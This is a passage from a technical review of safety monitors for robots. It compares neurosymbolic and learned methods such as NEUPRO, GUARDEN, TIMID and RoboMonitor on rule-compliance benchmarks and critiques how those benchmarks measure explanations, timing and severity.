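| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
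| Qwen3.5 9B with rules | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Without the rules, Qwen3.5 9B called almost every scene safe, so its high scores on soft and blunt objects are weak evidence that it can tell safe scenes from unsafe ones. NEUPRO's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because it gets properties such as sharpness from background knowledge that people supply. It only has to recognise the scissors and look up whether scissors are sharp. This design suits a workshop with a known set of tools, but it fails for any object whose properties nobody has entered, and a lookup by name would treat sheathed scissors as sharp.

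#### How accurate the explanations are

The evidence that NEUPRO identifies the right conditions is much weaker. Ye and colleagues tested it on eight conditions, and it was more accurate than both vision-language models on every one, but they used only five test images per condition. If each image provides one judgement, five correct answers out of five are compatible with a true accuracy of 55%.

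In one example image, the robot holds scissors close to a person, and NEUPRO's explanation names both facts. The evaluation did not measure how often the conditions NEUPRO named were the real reason for a violation.

### Rules with many conditions

Rule C has only two conditions, so splitting it can't help much. Building codes and advertising standards contain long lists of requirements and exceptions. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, developed GUARDEN to check images against such rules:

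1. Before any images arrive, a language model splits the rule into parts joined by "and", "or" and "not". It continues until each part describes the state of one object or the relation between two. A verifier scores each split and can ask for a better one.
2. For each image, a vision-language model chooses which objects and relations to look for.
3. Separate programs detect the objects, read any text and estimate depth. Fixed geometric rules then decide relations such as "inside" or "near".
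4. If the detector is less than 80% confident about an object, the vision-language model suggests another search word.
5. A program fills in the conditions and computes the verdict.

One rule in New York's building code forbids anything that narrows an escape route. GUARDEN turns this rule into a condition, simplified here as *an obstruction is inside the corridor and is not a permitted projection*. Given a picture of an air conditioner sticking into a corridor, GUARDEN reports a violation and identifies the air conditioner as the obstruction, although the rule doesn't mention air conditioners.

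#### What splitting the rules contributes

The test set, SafetyVisionBench, covers restaurant hygiene, building sites, social media posts and advertisements. It contains about 24,000 images that break a rule and 10,000 that look similar but don't. AI models generated the images, mostly from records of real violations, so the results may not carry over to photographs. The table averages the four areas' F1 scores, with Gemma 4 26B as the vision-language model throughout.

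| Method | How it judges a rule | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | whole rule at once | 51.9 |
| CLUE | asks the model about each condition, without the rule's full logical structure | 61.5 |
| GUARDEN without detectors | asks the model about each condition and keeps the logic | 68.6 |
| ETA | whole rule, with several attempts if the first answer is uncertain | 68.9 |
| GUARDEN | detectors and logic | 78.7 |

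GUARDEN beats ETA, the best of the other methods, by 9.8 points and CLUE by 17.2. CLUE lacks both GUARDEN's treatment of a rule's logical structure and its way of checking spatial relations, so the 17.2 points measure both differences together. Kim and colleagues take this gap as evidence that logical structure matters, but comparing CLUE with the version of GUARDEN without detectors separates the two differences better. That version beats CLUE by about 7 points, and the detectors add another 10, about half of which come from the advertisements.

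Asking a vision-language model about each condition is therefore a strong alternative. Combined with the logic, this method scored almost 17 points higher than asking the same model directly. But it did no better than ETA, which never splits the rule.

Splitting a rule badly brings little benefit. GUARDEN's mean F1 fell to 57.1 without the verifier that checks each split. It fell to 55.0 when relations between objects were removed, only three points above the score for the direct question. For a rule such as C, which depends on the relation between the scissors and a person, an incomplete neurosymbolic monitor could easily be worse than a good classifier.

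The benefit also depends on how complicated the rule is. This comparison uses the simplest and the most complicated third of the rules in each area, with the best competing method chosen separately for each area:

| Rules | GUARDEN, mean F1 | Best competitor in each area, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest third | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| Most complicated third | 76.6 | 65.8 |

Choosing the best competitor after the results are known favours the competitors, but GUARDEN clearly has a large advantage on complicated rules and none on simple ones. A test on another image collection, LlavaGuard, is consistent with this. Its rules are a flat list of categories with few conditions, and GUARDEN scored 71.1 to CLUE's 70.8. Rule C is closer to these simple rules than to a page of the building code.

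#### Naming the right rule

When asked directly about a rule, the model often reported violations of rules that had nothing to do with the image. Kim and colleagues measured this by checking social media images, each of which broke some rule, against 16 rules. In the image-rule pairs where the rule did not apply, the direct question produced a false violation 12.1% of the time, and GUARDEN 2.0%. GUARDEN lowered the rate for the rule on dangerous organisations from 52.8% to 7.8%, but raised it for the rule on graphic content from 2.8% to 8.2%.

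GUARDEN is better at identifying which rule an image breaks, which is the best evidence that combining perception with logic gives finer detail in at least one sense. A robot's model would make a similar mistake if it reported a violation of rule C because a knife and a person appeared in the same image, even though the knife was in a drawer.

The main F1 score also counts GUARDEN as correct if it names the violated rule, even if it reached that rule through the wrong condition. SafetyVisionBench therefore does not directly measure whether the named condition is right.

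#### Comparison with stronger models

Kim and colleagues also gave the rules directly to eight larger vision-language models. Gemini 3.0 Pro did best, with a mean F1 of 66.6, followed by Gemini 3.0 Flash with 64.7. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.8 and GPT-5.4 scored 59.2. GUARDEN reached 78.7 with the much smaller Gemma model, although it used GPT-5.4 to split the rules beforehand.

Newer models have since overtaken all eight. There appears to be no published comparison between a neurosymbolic robot monitor and the leading vision-language models of late 2026. NEUPRO's comparison used models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and Kapoor and colleagues compared their monitor with an even smaller model. A better model could close the gap, but it could also improve the neurosymbolic monitor. With GPT-5.4-mini in place of Gemma, GUARDEN's mean F1 rose to 81.8, while the same model scored 46.0 when asked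 directly.

Training is another way to close the gap. After several hours of training on images from one area, Gemma judged whole rules with an F1 of 81.2 on restaurant hygiene and 89.1 on building sites. GUARDEN scored 88.7 and 91.1 on the same images without any training. Gemma would also need new examples and more training whenever a rule changed, whereas GUARDEN only has to split the new rule.

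GUARDEN's main disadvantage for robots is that it is slow. It takes an estimated 8.6 to 11.6 s per image, even if many of the checks run in parallel. That is fast enough to review recordings overnight, but the arm could break rule B many times while GUARDEN processes one image.

### Missed objects and missing conditions

Logic adds no error if its inputs are correct and the formula expresses the rule. Otherwise, the monitor can give a clear but false explanation.

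If NEUPRO's object detector misses the person on the left, rule C appears to hold, as in the earlier example of a person who vanished from the detector's list. A missed object has the opposite effect when the violation is described with "not", as in "not wearing a hairnet". The food code requires kitchen staff to wear hair restraints, so a monitor that fails to detect a worker's hairnet reports a violation that did not happen.

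Kim and colleagues measured how often the detector failed to find a visible object with at least 80% confidence on the first attempt. After GUARDEN had collected useful search words from several hundred checks, the rate was about 5% for advertisements, 10% for building sites, 18% for social media and 20% for restaurants. GUARDEN then tries other search words, so the final miss rate should be lower. But even 5% is high when the object is a person next to scissors. A monitor could reduce the harm by reporting "undecided" when it cannot determine who is in the room.

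NEUPRO's arithmetic can also add a small error. When several objects have similar scores, its smooth version of "take the highest" gives a result above the highest score, by an amount that depends on a setting. With the setting at 0.1, five people who each score 0.30 produce a combined score of 0.46. Lowering the setting reduces the error, but training then concentrates more on the person with the highest score.

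Mistakes in splitting a rule can do more damage. For the rule against hidden advertising, GUARDEN's split omitted the condition that determines when the rule applies, and its F1 score on that rule was 1.3. After the researchers added the condition, the score rose to 100. Repairing two other rules raised their scores from 30.8 to 97.3 and from about 4 to 93.0. An explicit formula is useful here because an engineer can find the missing condition and add it, which nobody can do with a classifier's weights.

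In most of the splitting errors (86%), the conditions contained vague words such as "large" or "many", which often came from the rule itself. Some rules hardly split at all. For example, a British standard forbids gambling advertisements that appeal strongly to people under 18. GUARDEN splits this into whether a character, the text or the whole advertisement has such an appeal, and whether the advertiser took steps to limit it. The condition about the whole advertisement is almost the same as the original rule, so the vision-language model still has to make the difficult judgement. A rule that the arm must not handle objects "carelessly" near people would cause the same problem.

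### Finding the moment

Neither NEUPRO nor GUARDEN works on video, so their results don't show whether they would find the right moment. Vision-language models are weak at finding it. Pu and colleagues tested them on 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of household robots causing accidents. People had marked when the danger first became visible, the last moment to intervene, the point of no return and the impact.

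Claude Opus 4.1 raised an alarm in 93.6% of the videos. The alarm came before the danger was visible in 66.9% of all videos, and was on time, meaning after the danger became visible but before the last moment to intervene, in only 14.8%. GPT-5.1 was too early in 37.9% and on time in 13.9%. The best model, InternVL3.5-8B, was on time in 22.1%. All of these models date from 2025. Because every video contained an accident, a model that always raised an alarm would have a perfect detection rate, so we can only judge whether a model recognised the danger by when it raised the alarm.

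The moment a monitor should mark as the violation also depends on what the monitor is for. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle is leaning on the can. The robot lifts the can, the bottle falls, and an ordinary test counts the task as a success. SafeStage compares when the robot starts moving the can with when it has made the bottle safe. It assigns the violation to the start of the task, because that is when the robot should have acted differently. A monitor that looked only for falling objects would report the violation later and point an engineer to the wrong part of the recording. SafeStage uses the simulator's exact state, so it does not test whether a camera-based monitor could recognise that the bottle needs support.

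#### A rule about order, on video

*TIMID* (Gallego, Salanova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing temporal rules on video. It uses more than 1,000 simulated videos and eight real ones of small wheeled robots driving around a toy lion and a green ball. One rule is that robots must never be at the lion and the ball at the same time. The other is ¬lion U ball, which means no robot may visit the lion before one has visited the ball. This second rule has the same form as rule A for a single carry.

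TIMID itself is a neural network that takes the video and descriptions of the task and the mistake. It learns from one label per video, "mistake" or "no mistake", and estimates for each part of the video whether the mistake is present. The table gives F1 scores in per cent:

| Method | Never both at once | Ball before lion | Real videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 27.4 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
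| Qwen2.5 after training on the task | 30.7 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| TIMID | 49.1 | 42.0 | 26.8 |

The rule about order was harder for every method. A picture of a robot at the lion looks the same whether or not another robot has already been to the ball, so the method has to track what happened earlier. TIMID does better than the vision-language model, but it misses most of the mistakes and has to be retrained for each new kind of mistake.

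A formula for this rule needs only two conditions, "a robot is at the lion" and "a robot is at the ball". A detector could check both in each frame, and an automaton with three states would track their order. Gallego and colleagues didn't test this combination, although it is the most obvious test of whether a neurosymbolic monitor identifies the moment of a violation more reliably than a purely learned one.

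#### What the test collections label

To test a monitor's explanation over time, researchers need videos in which someone has marked which conditions held at each moment. None of these collections provides that:

| Collection | Material | Rule | Condition | Moment | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REASON | images of a real robot | yes | yes | no | no |
| SafetyVisionBench | generated images, no robots | yes | no | no | no |
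| TIMID's videos | simulated and real robots | yes | no | every 16 frames | no |
| HomeSafe-Bench (Pu and colleagues) | simulated and generated videos | type of hazard only | no | four moments | four levels |
| SafeStage | simulated robot arm | one per task | no | stage of the task | no |

No published video collection appears to label both which condition was violated and when. A simulator could produce one with fairly little effort. SafeManip, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, already uses the simulator's exact state to compute whether each predicate holds at each moment, and many simulators can also render camera images. A researcher could give a monitor only the images and compare its output with the computed predicates.

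Severity is even harder to compare, because it can mean two things. A robustness score measures how far the robot broke the rule, while Pu and colleagues' four levels measure how serious the injury or damage could be. Carrying a scalpel 4 cm too close to someone may be worse than carrying a blunt pair of scissors 20 cm too close. Vision-language models mostly overestimated how serious an accident would be, but some medium-sized models underestimated it. Luo and colleagues' OopsieVerse measures mechanical, heat and water damage to objects in a simulator. Such a measure could be used alongside a robustness score, but it needs a model of what damages each object.

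### Failures without a written rule

If the arm drops a cup on the way to the table, all three rules may still hold, because rule A counts a drop only if the gripper opened. Learned monitors can catch such faults without a rule for each one. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to identify, from the robot's cameras, the current phase of the task, whether something has gone wrong and whether the task is complete.

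The model first learned from 25 hours of robot recordings without such labels, by predicting what the cameras would record next given the robot's commands. After further training on 52 labelled runs, it identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time. Detecting failures took more labelled runs. Average precision, which summarises precision over all alarm thresholds, rose from 45.9% with 52 runs to 72.0% with 100.

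Gemini Robotics ER 2, a 2026 model for robots, was given a few labelled examples in its instructions and no further training. It identified the phase correctly 74.7% of the time and had an average precision of 32.5% for failures. Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller vision-language model, reached 91.2% and 61.0% after training on the 100 labelled runs. Training on the task can therefore matter more than a model's size. This is another reason for caution about NEUPRO's lead over models that were not trained on its task.

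In 40 trials on a real two-armed robot packing reels, RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. It triggered no unnecessary recoveries, although with 40 trials the true rate could be as high as 7%. Each verdict took about 0.2 s, which leaves some of rule B's half second for braking.

Other detectors monitor the robot's own predictions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes STAC, which checks whether the actions a policy plans at one moment agree with those it planned a moment earlier. STAC detected 99% of failures in which the robot behaved erratically. A robot that consistently does the wrong thing can pass this check, so the same work adds a vision-language model to judge the robot's progress.

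Comparisons with vision-language models can depend on how researchers turn the models' answers into alarms. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B answers at every step whether the robot is failing, and a single "yes" marks the whole run as a failure. As with an "always" rule, one mistaken "yes" is enough to cause a false alarm. Requiring several "yes" answers in a row might improve the model's score without changing the model.

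RoboMonitor can show that a failure happened while one arm was handing a reel to the other, but not which condition was broken. Like an anomaly detector, it can also miss an arm carrying scissors past someone during an otherwise normal delivery, so a robot near people needs written rules as well.

A learned monitor could also supply conditions to a formula. For rule A, a phase such as "transport" could show that the arm is still carrying an object. But even after training on 100 runs, RoboMonitor wrongly reported a phase change between about 3% of pairs of neighbouring observations, and a single false change could trigger a false alarm for rule A.
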